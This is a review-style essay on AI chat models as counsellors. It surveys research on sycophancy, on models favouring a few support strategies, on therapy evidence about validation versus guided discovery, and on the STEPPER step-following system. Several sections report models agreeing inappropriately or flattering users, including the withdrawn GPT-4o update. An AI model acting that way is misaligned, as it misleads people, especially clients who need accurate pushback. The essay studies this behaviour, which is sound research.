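Developers can also replace human raters with an LLM judge, a language model that scores replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write criteria for 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy. Although their request didn't mention sycophancy, the criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised replies that "challenge the user's position". These criteria treat endorsing a user's beliefs as if it were validating their feelings.

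The team then trained a small Llama model on each set of criteria, and separate copies on criteria that favoured the opposite value. On average, models trained on the original criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite criteria. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points. These effects are consistent but modest, and the team had deliberately picked values likely to cause problems. When they picked 20 values at random, training on the original criteria increased inappropriate agreement for some values and reduced it for others.

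Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, without any training. Across 14 models, it raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A counselling app that shows the model notes on its clients might have a similar effect.

#### Agreement before preference training

Models show some of this agreement before anyone rates their responses. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, saved at different stages of training, on multiple-choice questions. A model might resist a suggested answer only because it was already very confident in its own, so the team measured how far the model's answer was ahead of the suggested one and how much of that lead the suggestion removed.

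Base models, which have learned only from large amounts of text, already shifted towards an answer suggested in the question. They shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answer when the user objected afterwards ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right."). Every version with further training gave way to this objection more often than its base model did. Some of those versions had been fine-tuned only on example conversations, so preference training can't be the only cause.

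These were fairly small models answering factual questions, but worried clients object in a similar way. A counsellor asks a client why she thinks her friend is angry, and the client says, "No, she definitely is." If the counsellor gives way, guided discovery stops.

### What developers ask for

Developers intend their models to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, used the words "empathetic" and "engaging". They also quote Anthropic's 2024 account of Claude's character, which describes a "warm relationship" with users. These phrases don't call for agreement, but the warmth experiment suggests that training for warmth might also make a model agree more. A large company's training may balance warmth and accuracy better than a simple round of fine-tuning does.

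OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), the model had become "excessively flattering to the point of unreliability". OpenAI later published a post-mortem titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites OpenAI among those who suggest that preference training, commonly done with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can strengthen sycophancy because the preference signals favour agreeable replies. But the paper adds that it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or the two together cause the problem. So the GPT-4o episode shows that a major developer can release a sycophantic model by mistake, but it is much weaker evidence about which step of training was responsible.

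It seems hard to remove the agreement without also removing the warmth. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, score warmth and agreement separately over conversations with five user messages. In their running example, a team lead is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline and insists, without evidence, that the colleague did it deliberately. A good reply acknowledges the frustration and keeps saying that there is no evidence of intent. Under sustained pressure, the eight models they tested tended to give in to the user, or to reply coldly when instructed to put accuracy first.

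Training against sycophancy can also make a model too critical. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses preference training to reduce social sycophancy and warns that a model trained to push back may start criticising users who did nothing wrong. In counselling, unwarranted criticism could be worse than too much comfort.

### Favouring a few strategies

Agreement is only one habit. Another line of research asks whether models rely too heavily on a few ways of helping. In these tests, a model reads a conversation up to some point, picks a support strategy from a fixed list (such as asking a question, reflecting a feeling or making a suggestion) and writes the reply. Researchers then calculate two scores:

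- **Accuracy** is how well the model's choices match the strategies in the original conversations.
- **Strategy preference bias** is how far the model's overall pattern of choices departs from the ideal one. Lower is better.

Two teams tried to reduce the bias. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, had a model answer each conversation ten times. They rewarded it for choosing consistently if it chose the right strategy at least once, and for trying a wider range of strategies if it never did.

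Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, generated many alternative continuations of 100 conversations. A language model scored the strategies and replies in these continuations, and the team paired high-scoring ones with low-scoring ones for preference training.

The table shows each model's bias scores before training, after ordinary fine-tuning, and after each team's own method. ESConv and ExTES are two collections of emotional-support conversations.

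| Study and data | Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Team's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, ESConv | Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.22 | 1.79 | 1.12 |
| Zhou and colleagues, ESConv | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 1.30 | 1.03 |
| Zhou and colleagues, ExTES | Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.87 | 1.06 | 0.64 |
| Zhou and colleagues, ExTES | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.85 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Zhao and colleagues, ExTES | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.18 | 2.65 | 1.11 |
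| Zhao and colleagues, ExTES | Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.47 | 2.34 | 1.92 |
| Zhao and colleagues, ExTES | Gemma 2 9B | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.54 |

Zhou and colleagues' method roughly halved the bias on ESConv. On ExTES the fall was much larger, but ordinary fine-tuning had already achieved most of it. Zhao and colleagues' method reduced Llama's bias only very slightly compared with the untouched model. The improvement over ordinary fine-tuning was much larger because ordinary fine-tuning had more than doubled the bias. Gemma's bias increased with their method, although a lighter form of the same training reduced it slightly, to 1.23.

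Scores from the two papers aren't comparable. The same Llama model starts at 3.85 on ExTES in one and 1.18 in the other, probably in part because Zhao and colleagues merged the dataset's 16 strategies into eight.

A model can also have a low bias score and still choose poorly. When Zhou and colleagues put two examples in Llama's prompt, its bias on ESConv fell to 0.81, the lowest of any method they tried with that model. But its accuracy was only 12.6 out of 100, about half the 24.3 their own method achieved.

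The studies also disagree about where the bias comes from. Zhou and colleagues argue that it begins in a model's initial training and that uneven fine-tuning data is only part of the cause. Their evidence is mostly that a remedy based on this idea works, which is indirect support. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, ordinary fine-tuning clearly made Llama's bias worse, and preference training reversed that effect. Preference training therefore isn't always the cause, and its effect depends on what the preferred replies have in common.

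A bigger problem for counselling is that the "right" strategy is whatever a crowdworker playing the supporter did next, in ESConv, or whatever ChatGPT wrote, in ExTES. The bias score also doesn't show which strategy a model favours, so a model that nearly always asks questions could score as badly as one that nearly always reassures.

### Good replies without a plan for the session

Almost any bad habit in a model can be attributed to preference training by assuming that raters like the habit. Too much comforting would mean that they like comfort, too much advice that they like practical help, and constant questions that they like a model that seems interested. Each of these may be true of some raters, but an explanation that fits too much advice and too many questions equally well doesn't predict which one a new model will show. A proper test would check whether raters choose replies with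 more advice or more questions, and then whether training on those choices increases the habit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether raters prefer agreement, and found a weaker preference than is commonly assumed.

An alternative explanation is that models learn to write good single replies but not to pursue a goal over a session. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, point out that developers usually give a model feedback on one reply at a time or a single score at the end of a conversation. The benefit of a strategy may only appear several turns later, and neither kind of feedback shows which earlier choice produced it.

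A rater who sees only the turn where a counsellor proposes a role-play may find the proposal abrupt next to a kind reflection or a sensible question. The rater never sees the client get better at the difficult conversation ten turns later. Rating single replies would explain why the models in *Move by Move* almost never started an exercise but could continue one. It could also lead different models to develop different habits, depending on which replies their raters liked. One weakness of this explanation is that it could fit nearly any habit. But it does predict that feedback covering more of the conversation will produce more of the steps whose benefits appear later.

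Zou and colleagues' own system, AFlow, is a partial test. It explores different ways a conversation could continue, scores them, and uses the scores to credit the earlier choices that led to them. On ExTES, it picked the dataset's strategy 64.5% of the time, compared with 57.8% for GPT-4o and 60.5% for Claude 3.5, a modest gain in the predicted direction. However, the test still grades one choice at a time, and AFlow looks at most three steps past the choice it is evaluating, so a role-play that takes ten turns to help would get little credit.

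Feedback on whole conversations would also need to measure whether the client was helped. People in Cheng and colleagues' conflict experiment gave their ratings after a full eight-round conversation, and they still preferred the chatbot that took their side. A model trained on clients' satisfaction at the end of a session could learn to agree with them throughout. Training it to help would require some record of what happened afterwards, such as whether the client had the difficult conversation and how it went, which takes much longer to collect than a rating.

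## Is validation enough to help a client change?

Researchers who study human therapy have records of how clients felt before, during and after treatment, which chatbot developers mostly lack. These records give mixed evidence on whether validation is enough. Depressed people improve in therapies that consist mainly of listening and support, and they do nearly as well as people in structured therapies. But how often a therapist reflects a client's feelings is almost unrelated to whether the client gets better. Some evidence also suggests that questions and techniques help, though the evidence on questions covers only short periods.

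### How a problem can survive a sympathetic conversation

The case for guidance begins with an argument from CBT therapists that anxiety and depression often sustain themselves, and that a kind conversation can leave the cycle intact or even become part of it.

In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), frightening thoughts drive people to repeat acts that relieve the fear. A man with OCD might worry that he left the stove on and ask his wife, who tells him it's off. He feels better within seconds. But he learns from the relief that asking works, and he never finds out what would have happened if he had stayed unsure. When the doubt comes back, he asks again. People who are anxious about their health or their friendships can get into the same loop, and reassurance such as "I'm sure she doesn't think that" may keep it going.

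The guided step here is exposure. The client leaves the house without checking the stove or asking whether it is off, and puts up with the anxiety. He should learn that the anxiety becomes bearable without an answer, and find the house unharmed when he gets home. The therapist avoids telling him that the stove is off, since that would be more reassurance.

This criticism doesn't strictly apply to validation, since "It's horrible not to be sure" doesn't tell him anything about the stove. But it may still comfort him enough that he comes back for more. His wife will eventually get tired of the question, but a chat model will keep answering it however often he asks.

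Validation may not be enough when a client avoids what she fears. A woman who expects her colleagues to laugh at her says nothing in meetings. Nobody laughs, and she puts this down to having kept quiet. A counsellor may be right to tell her "It makes sense that you didn't speak", but her prediction stays as strong as before. The counsellor could ask what evidence she has, such as whether anyone has ever laughed at a colleague. That might weaken the belief, but she has few experiences of her own to draw on because she has avoided speaking. An exposure exercise would give her some. She writes down what she expects, makes one comment in Thursday's meeting, and compares what happens with her prediction.

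In depression, people often stop seeing friends and doing things they used to enjoy. They then have less to enjoy, which seems to confirm that nothing is worth doing. A therapist and client might plan a twenty-minute walk with a friend and record the client's mood before and after. The aim is to bring back some enjoyment and test the belief that there won't be any. Planning helps because someone who waits until they feel like going may wait for months.

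A counsellor who only reflects a client's feelings could easily join the client in rumination, which means going over a problem again and again without getting any closer to a decision. When two people do this together, psychologists call it co-rumination. For example, a client describes an argument with her sister, the listener says how hurtful that sounds, and the client remembers another hurtful detail. After an hour, they may both feel closer to each other but have decided nothing.

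Asking a client who ruminates to weigh the evidence can fail too, because they will often keep weighing it at length. Metacognitive therapy targets the rumination itself. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Metacognitive Therapy for Depression* describes a ten-session treatment in which clients first learn how the therapy explains depression, then identify what triggers their rumination and practise directing their attention. Next they challenge the belief that they can't control their rumination, and only later any belief that it does them good. This order makes sense because someone who thinks rumination is uncontrollable has little reason to try to stop.

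These accounts explain how validation could leave a client stuck, but they don't show how often it does. They also depend on the counsellor having correctly worked out what is keeping the problem going. Someone grieving for a parent, for example, may not be avoiding or misjudging anything.

### Comforting a feeling and questioning a thought

Real sessions mix validation with questions, so it's hard to tell what each one does. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability*, separated them in an experiment with 389 adults in China. Each person read a short story about an everyday stress, such as a friend not answering a message, along with a negative automatic thought about it. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they believed the thought and how bad they felt.

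They then read one of four texts and gave their ratings again. The researchers had drafted the texts with DeepSeek, a Chinese chat model, and edited them to a similar length. The neutral text contained general remarks about stressful thoughts. Of the other three, one validated the feeling, one contained questions about evidence and other explanations, and one validated the feeling before moving on to the questions. Finally, participants rated how pushy or disrespectful the text felt and wrote a more balanced thought of their own, which two coders scored from 0 to 3.

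| Text | Fall in belief | Fall in bad feelings | How pushy it felt (1–7) | Quality of own new thought (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.29 | 0.25 | 3.00 | 1.40 |
| Validation | 0.58 | 0.74 | 2.67 | 1.80 |
| Questions | 0.77 | 0.51 | 3.41 | 2.02 |
| Validation, then questions | 1.00 | 0.83 | 2.84 | 2.34 |

Validation alone eased bad feelings more than questions alone, but weakened the belief less. Combining the two weakened the belief most and felt less pushy than questions alone. The combination also eased bad feelings more than validation alone, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

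Validation also had some of the effect that CBT seeks through questions. People who read the validating text believed the negative thought less afterwards, even though Liu and colleagues had deliberately kept strong challenges out of the text. This may be because the validation itself offered a milder interpretation of the event. Their sample sentence, "It is understandable to feel upset after a setback", calls the event a setback, which is milder than "I am not capable enough".

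The participants were imagining a problem, and about four in five were between 18 and 25. They gave their second ratings straight after reading, and nobody replied to their answers. The scoring of the new thoughts also favoured the questioning texts, because those texts encouraged people to separate facts from inferences, which a top mark required. Even in the best group, average belief ended at 3.8, close to the middle of the scale. The experiment gives decent support to validating first and questioning second in a single message, but it didn't test whether the change lasts for months, as a depressed client needs it to.

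### Do questions and techniques predict improvement?

In an Ohio State University study, depressed patients tended to improve more after sessions in which their therapist used more Socratic questioning. According to PsyPost's *Socratic questioning* (2015), which reprints the university's announcement, 55 patients had a 16-week course of cognitive therapy and reported their symptoms at the start of each session. Researchers estimated how much Socratic questioning the therapist used from videos of each patient's first three sessions. Daniel Strunk, one of the researchers, said that questioning predicted improvement beyond what the therapeutic relationship predicted.

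In the announcement's example, a man thinks he is a total failure because his marriage ended. The therapist might ask whether everyone who gets divorced is a failure, and what evidence there is that he has succeeded at something. The researchers hope patients learn to ask themselves such questions and keep doing so after therapy ends. The first question is rather leading by Padesky's standards, since it has only one sensible answer. So we can't tell from the result whether guided discovery helps more than questions meant to change the patient's mind.

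In later work from the same group, Vittorio, Braun and colleagues (2021) found that questioning predicted improvement more strongly in clients with a pessimistic bias and in those not taking antidepressants. The finding about pessimistic bias fits the theory well, because someone whose thoughts are unrealistically bleak has more to gain from checking them. The sample was again 55 depressed adults, so these may well be the same people. In the group's 2022 paper, *Using Socratic Questioning to promote cognitive change and achieve depressive symptom reduction*, Vittorio, Murphy and colleagues report evidence that the questions reduce symptoms by changing how clients think.

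This would be much more convincing if other teams replicated it. *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery* (2023) reports that there is little research, which has found a benefit from one session to the next but has not examined how patients were doing at the end of therapy. Researchers have also lacked a good measure of how well therapists carry out the whole process. The *Socratic Dialogue Rating Scale Manual* (2023) is an attempt to supply one. Raters use it to judge competence in all four of Padesky's stages, so that researchers can test whether skill is related to outcome.

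The evidence is stronger for larger methods than for individual questions. Homework, planned activities and the full procedure of testing and revising thoughts are all associated with better results at the end of treatment. But much of this evidence comes from trials of complete treatments, in which clients also had a supportive therapist and a regular appointment, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit is due to the method.

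Therapists in guided online CBT write to their clients, so researchers can study what they do more closely by labelling every message. In *What therapists do during guidance in individually tailored internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy*, three things therapists did early in treatment were associated with larger falls in depression. The table shows the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

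| Early therapist behaviour | Correlation with improvement |
|---|---|
| Empathetic remarks | 0.34 |
| Reinforcing what the client did | 0.33 |
| Feedback and guidance | 0.31 |

Empathy and guidance thus predicted improvement about equally well. None of the therapist behaviours measured in the middle or at the end of treatment predicted it. The researchers tested several behaviours in three phases of treatment, so one or two of these correlations could be due to chance. Still, the pattern gives no reason to think that only the guidance helped.

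### How well does therapy work without the techniques?

Non-directive supportive therapy is the closest thing to a test of validation by itself. The therapist listens, reflects and encourages but doesn't teach skills or steer the client towards a solution. Clients get regular appointments and time to explore their problems as well as validation. But if guidance were essential, this therapy should do little for depression.

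Validation helps quite a lot. *Non-directive supportive therapy for depression* (2024) combines 48 randomised trials with 5,075 participants. People given supportive therapy ended up 0.53 standard deviations better off than people in control groups, usually considered a medium effect. Results varied considerably between trials, and the likely effect in a new setting ranges from zero to about 1.1 standard deviations.

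Supportive therapy did slightly worse than other therapies, by 0.21 standard deviations. Adding this to supportive therapy's own benefit of 0.53 puts the benefit of other therapies at about 0.74, so supportive therapy delivers roughly 70% of it. This estimate is approximate because the two figures come from different sets of comparisons, but it suggests that techniques add a useful amount to support, which already helps.

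Even 0.21 may overstate the gap. Researchers often include supportive therapy only as a comparison for the treatment they are studying, and may design it to fail. For example, its therapists might have less training or be told not to discuss a client's main problem in any useful way. In the trials where supportive therapy was not the control treatment, the gap was only 0.05, with a plausible range from 0.17 in favour of other therapies to 0.07 in favour of supportive therapy.

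An earlier meta-analysis, *The efficacy of non-directive supportive therapy for adult depression* (2012), combined 31 studies and found nearly the same figures, with a benefit of 0.58 over control groups and a disadvantage of 0.20 against other therapies. The disadvantage disappeared once the analysis accounted for researcher allegiance, meaning the researchers' preference for one of the treatments.

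Supporters of structured therapy can reasonably object that the effect of researchers' allegiance is hard to interpret. Researchers who favour CBT may run unfair trials, or they may favour it because they have seen it work better, and statistical adjustment can't separate these explanations. The trials that treat supportive therapy as a serious treatment may also have researchers who favour it. But accounting for study quality has a similar effect to adjusting for allegiance. *The efficacy of individual humanistic-experiential therapies for the treatment of depression* cites a large meta-analysis in which supportive counselling did worse than other therapies overall, but not when the analysis included only studies with a low risk of bias.

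More structure doesn't reliably lead to better results either. *The effects of fifteen evidence-supported therapies for adult depression* (2020) draws on 385 comparisons between a therapy and a control condition. The smallest effect, 0.38, was for the "Coping with Depression" course, a structured programme that teaches skills. Such differences may depend on who took part in each set of trials, so they are a poor basis for ranking therapies. But if more structure reliably improved results, we would expect a less structured therapy to have the smallest effect.

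The two treatments may improve different symptoms, which the average scores would not show. *Symptom-specific effects of counselling for depression compared to cognitive–behavioural therapy* uses records from ordinary psychological services to compare CBT with counselling for depression, which is based on Rogers's approach. CBT seemed to act directly on excessive worry, trouble relaxing and the expectation that something awful would happen, while counselling seemed to act directly on thoughts of being a failure.

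That is an odd result for the theory behind guided discovery, since "I'm a failure" is the kind of thought that CBT therapists question. Perhaps people feel less like failures after months with someone who takes them seriously. But the results changed considerably depending on whether the researchers measured improvement from the first session or the second, so they are not yet a sound basis for choosing a treatment. The worry finding at least fits the argument about reassurance and avoidance, which is strongest for anxiety. The trials of supportive therapy above were all of depression, so they are much weaker evidence about a client with OCD.

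### Relationship or technique?

Psychotherapists have argued for decades about why quite different therapies produce similar results. In the common-factors view, therapies work mainly through what they share, including a trusting relationship, a believable explanation of the problem and the expectation of getting better. Others hold the specific-techniques view, that particular procedures, such as exposure or testing a thought, cause much of the change.

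Common-factors writers often cite estimates that Michael Lambert published in 1992. National Elf Service's *Are the specific techniques used by different psychotherapists likely to help people* reports that he attributed 40% of improvement to things outside therapy, 30% to the therapeutic relationship, 15% to clients' expectations and 15% to specific techniques. These estimates treat the relationship and the techniques as separate contributions that add up. But if a client will only attempt an exposure exercise with a therapist she trusts, there is no correct way to divide her improvement between the two.

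Research on the therapeutic relationship provides a better argument. *Psychotherapy relationships that work III* summarises a task force's review of 16 meta-analyses, each linking an element of the relationship to outcome. The experts rated nine elements as demonstrably effective and seven as probably effective, and concluded that the relationship contributes to outcome whatever the type of treatment. Of Rogers's conditions, empathy and positive regard have good support, and genuineness has somewhat weaker support. Therapists who affirm and validate their clients also tend to get better results by the end of therapy.

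Common-factors writers can also point to how early some clients improve. *Early response in cognitive-behavior therapy for syndromes of medically unexplained symptoms* reports that Ilardi and Craighead attributed early improvement in CBT for depression to a collaborative relationship, frequent appointments, a rationale for the treatment and an explicit procedure that the therapist presents as central to recovery. With patients who have unexplained physical symptoms, therapists spend most of the first sessions listening and validating their suffering. Being believed may be new to these patients after years of frustrating medical appointments.

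Those who favour specific techniques reply that a good relationship may result from improvement. For example, a client who feels better in week three may like her therapist more in week four. They also look for what changes when a client improves. The editorial *Contemporary Issues in Defining the Mechanisms of Cognitive Behavior Therapy* describes a small study by Lemmens and colleagues of sudden gains, which are large, stable improvements between one session and the next. Compared with control sessions, the sessions before a gain differed most in measures of behavioural change. The working alliance, meaning the bond between client and therapist and their agreement about what they are doing, was high before and after the gains.

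In the pilot study *Common Factors of Psychotherapy in Inpatients With Major Depressive Disorder*, patients who improved and patients who didn't had similar scores for the therapeutic relationship. The groups differed in how much therapy clarified the patient's motives and, in the patients' own ratings, in how actively the therapist helped with problems.

But neither result shows that the relationship was unimportant. A consistently strong alliance can't explain why a client improved in a particular week, yet the client might have dropped out without it. The effect of technique is also hard to judge, because if therapists follow a treatment plan more closely when a client is struggling, close adherence will coincide with poor progress even if the plan helps.

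*The Temporal Associations of Therapeutic Alliance and Manual Adherence* examined whether alliance and adherence came before or after symptom improvement in 164 patients assigned to CBT for depression. The researchers predicted that early adherence to the manual would precede improvement and that a better alliance would follow it. According to the editorial, their first analyses linked neither alliance nor adherence to earlier or later symptom change. Further analyses found only that patients who had already improved tended to find the therapy more helpful. These results give little support to either position, although the adherence measure was a single item that therapists filled in about themselves.

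The common-factors position doesn't imply that validation is enough, so the dispute matters less for AI counselling than it first seems. The alliance includes agreement on goals and tasks, and Ilardi and Craighead's list includes a rationale and an explicit procedure. A counsellor who validates but proposes nothing provides only part of what common-factors writers think therapies share. The clinician in *Move by Move* was building an alliance without reflecting anything when they suggested starting with the client's depression and asked whether that sounded all right.

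Clients may not separate validation from guidance. Patients interviewed for *The Synergistic Process of Improvement in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Major Depression* said that Socratic questioning gave them new ways of seeing things, but they also took the questions as a sign that the therapist was genuinely interested in them. The researchers concluded that the timing of an intervention seemed to matter as much as the choice of intervention.

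### Why counting reflections tells us so little

Therapist empathy predicts outcome, but reflections, the most obvious way of showing empathy, hardly predict it at all. Earlier meta-analyses put the correlation between empathy and outcome at 0.28, which is moderate by the standards of therapy research. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 43 samples covering 2,710 clients, found a correlation of 0.02 between the presence or frequency of reflections and effectiveness.

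The researchers found no benefit from reflections at any point they checked. Reflections didn't predict what the client did in the next turn (−0.01), how helpful clients found that moment when they reviewed a recording (0.04), how the session went overall (0.01) or how the client was doing after therapy (0.03). The next-turn result is especially hard to reconcile with the view that reflection helps, because it can't be explained by everything else that happens before the end of treatment.

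These findings call for some caution, partly because Elliott and colleagues entered a result as zero when a study reported only that it wasn't significant, which pulls the average towards zero. The plausible range for outcome after therapy runs from −0.06 to 0.13, so a small benefit is still possible. Much of the research comes from motivational interviewing for substance misuse, though the type of therapy made no detectable difference. Reflections of change talk (0.12) and reflections that summarised several things the client had said (0.15) did slightly better than the rest, but neither result was statistically significant.

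Larson co-wrote the meta-analysis and, in an article about it, *Empathic Reflections by Themselves Are Not Effective*, warns counsellors against thinking of reflection as parroting the client. The meta-analysis gives this warning little direct support. Complex reflections, which add a guess about the client's meaning (SAMHSA's thoughtful guesser), did no better than simple ones (Padesky's "humble parrot"), possibly because a more ambitious guess is more likely to be wrong.

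Counting other kinds of therapist statements doesn't show a clear link to outcome either. *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, a systematic review, includes eight studies of symptoms and reports both positive and negative correlations. One likely reason is that good therapists adjust to the client. A therapist may reflect more when a client is upset or stuck, so frequent reflection can accompany slow progress even if each reflection helps. If we dismiss reflection because its frequency doesn't predict outcome, we should dismiss sticking to a manual on the same grounds.

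Reflection could still be necessary even though its correlation with outcome is near zero. Suppose that a client needs to feel understood before she will try anything difficult, and that most therapists already reflect enough for that. Further reflections would then add nothing, so their number would be unrelated to outcome, but a client whose therapist never reflected might quit in the first week. Neither the meta-analysis nor a count of how often a chat model reflects could test this.

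Elliott and colleagues looked at studies that follow a conversation turn by turn to see what makes a reflection work. In a successful exchange, the client describes something distressing, the therapist puts it into words, and the client confirms or corrects the wording. Their example is a client they call Paula, whose therapy went well. In a late session, she says she has started standing up for herself but worries about overdoing it. The therapist sums this up as a balance between taking control and not being too aggressive, and Paula agrees before the therapist has finished speaking.

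In an earlier session, the therapist made an ambitious guess about why Paula felt like a failure. Paula said nothing, sighed heavily, was silent for another 8.8 seconds and then said "no". Elliott and colleagues think a therapist trained in this kind of analysis would probably have recognised the first silence and the sigh as disagreement, and could have adjusted the guess. A simple count of reflections would not distinguish this exchange from the later one, because it would record one reflection in each.

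## How does a model carry out a counselling plan step by step?

Paula's therapist had to notice that a guess had failed before going further. Similarly, a model carrying out a therapeutic plan has to determine at every turn whether the client's last answer completes the current step or the step needs more work.

The most detailed design is STEPPER, a model that Lee and colleagues trained on a dataset they built, PSY-STEP. STEPPER works through a written list of actions, and at each turn it either repeats the current action or goes on to the next. Other systems choose from a set of possible moves, look for gaps in their information about the client, or change the therapy between sessions.

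### Writing the practice conversations

Real counselling transcripts are private, so Lee and colleagues had language models, mainly OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini, write the conversations. They based these on an existing collection of negative thoughts that people had written for invented characters.

A thought such as "No one really cares about me" doesn't separate what a client would complain about from the belief underneath. The team therefore prompted a model to split each thought into parts. For this client, it produced:

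- Surface problem: feeling discouraged because people don't come to my parties.
- Triggering situation: planning a party and remembering how few people came to earlier ones.
- Automatic thoughts: no one wants to spend time with me, and people must think I'm boring or unimportant.

A counsellor who saw only the surface problem might offer tips on invitations, which could help if the invitations were bad. But CBT targets automatic thoughts, and a model can't learn to look for them if its training data doesn't separate the complaint from the belief.

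Each profile also includes one of eight attitudes to counselling. For example, a guarded client plays problems down, while an over-compliant one keeps agreeing and hides their real feelings. The party host is over-compliant, so a counsellor can easily think that a step has worked.

Every conversation has two stages. The first, diagnostic stage always uses the same four actions, because the counsellor doesn't yet know what is wrong. The counsellor identifies the surface problem, then the trigger, then the automatic thoughts, and finally prepares to work on those thoughts. The instructions forbid advice at this stage and tell the client not to reveal the trigger or the thoughts before the fifth turn.

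A model then reads the diagnostic conversation and writes a plan for the intervention stage. It chooses one of 12 CBT strategies, such as examining the evidence for a thought, checking how likely the worst outcome is, or trying a new behaviour to test a belief. It turns that strategy into five to seven actions of a few words each, and the last is always "End session".

Each action should be something an observer could see the counsellor do. For a client who is afraid to cycle after a crash, the list of actions includes "rate likelihood of outcomes", which is clear enough. It also includes "empower choice through realism", but it's hard to picture what a counsellor would say to do that.

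In the finished conversations, each counsellor turn contains brief private reasoning, the name of the current action, and the words the client hears. The counsellor may repeat an action but may not skip one, change the order or add a new one.

GPT-4o then scored each conversation on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which rates general and CBT-specific skills in a CBT session from 0 to 6. The team discarded any conversation that scored 4 or below on any item or departed from the plan. This left 6,425 conversations (67.71%), with an average of 18 exchanges each.

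Three mental health professionals rated 130 of these and gave average scores between 4.83 and 4.96 out of 5. The one full conversation in the paper gives some reason to doubt these very high scores. Its client profile describes an artist who is afraid to share her work online, but the client talks about a swimming partner who might think she swims badly. The intervention plan concerns the artwork, while the action labels in the conversation come from a different list. This may only be a mistake in assembling the appendix, but the filter should catch mismatches of this kind.

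The swimming conversation also goes very smoothly. The counsellor asks the client whether there was any evidence that people were judging her, and she says, "I guess not really." A real client with this belief could probably offer some evidence, such as a smirk or a remark. The counsellor completes all seven intervention actions in seven exchanges, and the client has a more balanced thought by the sixth.

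One likely reason is that a single model wrote both sides of each stage in one go, so it could have the client reach each insight when the plan called for it. If the rest of the dataset is similar, a model trained on it learns which step comes next better than it learns what to do when a step fails.

### Repeat the step or go on?

STEPPER starts each stage with its list of actions. At every turn, it then does the following:

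1. Read the conversation so far, the action it carried out last, and the next action on the list.
2. Write a short private note on whether the last action has achieved its purpose.
3. Keep the same action if it hasn't, or advance to the next if it has.
4. Write a reply that carries out the chosen action.
5. Wait for the client's answer and start again, until the stage is over.

The action at turn *t*, *a*ₜ, must be either *a*ₜ₋₁ or the action that follows *a*ₜ₋₁ on the list. The order of the steps matters because a language model generates text from beginning to end, so STEPPER's decision is already part of the text that shapes its reply.

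The diagnostic half of the swimming conversation shows the counsellor staying on an action. When it reaches the automatic thoughts, the counsellor asks about a recent practice, and the client describes her partner gliding through the water while she splashes around. This comparison doesn't yet reveal what she fears, so the counsellor stays on the same action and asks what was going through her mind. She answers that others must think she isn't good enough and that she'll embarrass herself every time she swims. The counsellor stays for one more turn to ask how this affects her practice, then advances.

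STEPPER has no formula for deciding when an action has achieved its purpose. It learned to judge this from its training conversations, so its judgement is only as good as the judgements in them. An over-compliant client who says "Yes, you're right" could easily make it move on too early.

The rule also lets STEPPER move only forward. Suppose a client reveals halfway through the intervention that her father died last month. STEPPER can respond kindly in its next reply, but it can't return to the diagnostic stage or write a new plan, because it plans only once, between the stages. A human therapist would probably put the original plan aside.

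STEPPER uses a fairly small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Lee and colleagues kept those numbers fixed and trained two adapters, small sets of additional numbers that change how the model behaves. The planner adapter reads the diagnostic conversation and writes the plan and its actions. The utterance adapter runs at every turn, decides whether to stay or advance, and writes the reply. Because the adapters are separate, Lee and colleagues can train each one on its own criteria, so making the replies warmer doesn't have to change the plans.

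#### Training on better and worse replies

After this first round of training, the team refined both adapters with preference training. GPT-4o played a client, and STEPPER wrote ten possible replies at each turn. GPT-4o also scored each reply from 1 to 5 on empathy, clarity and consistency with the planned action. The reply with the highest average score went into the conversation. The two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring replies were used to form 26,576 pairs of preferred and rejected replies in total.

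The planner went through a similar process, with 6,136 pairs. The judge scored each plan on how complete it was, whether this client could realistically manage it, and how well the actions matched it.

One of the pairs shows how this can improve the decision to move to the next action. A client who believes he always fails has just said that his last performance review was positive. The rejected reply stays on the current action and asks him for examples that contradict the belief, although he has just given one. The preferred reply points out that he is noticing such examples and asks him for a more balanced view of his performance.

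Zou and colleagues' objection to feedback on single replies applies here too, since GPT-4o grades one turn at a time. But the grade also depends on the planned action, so a proposal to start a role-play that looks abrupt by itself may still score well if a role-play is the next step in the plan. A good plan therefore partly substitutes for feedback on a whole session.

Averaging the scores weakens this a little. A warm, clear reply that didn't follow the plan might score 1 for consistency and 5 for the other two, the same average as a blunter reply that followed the plan and scored 5, 2 and 4.

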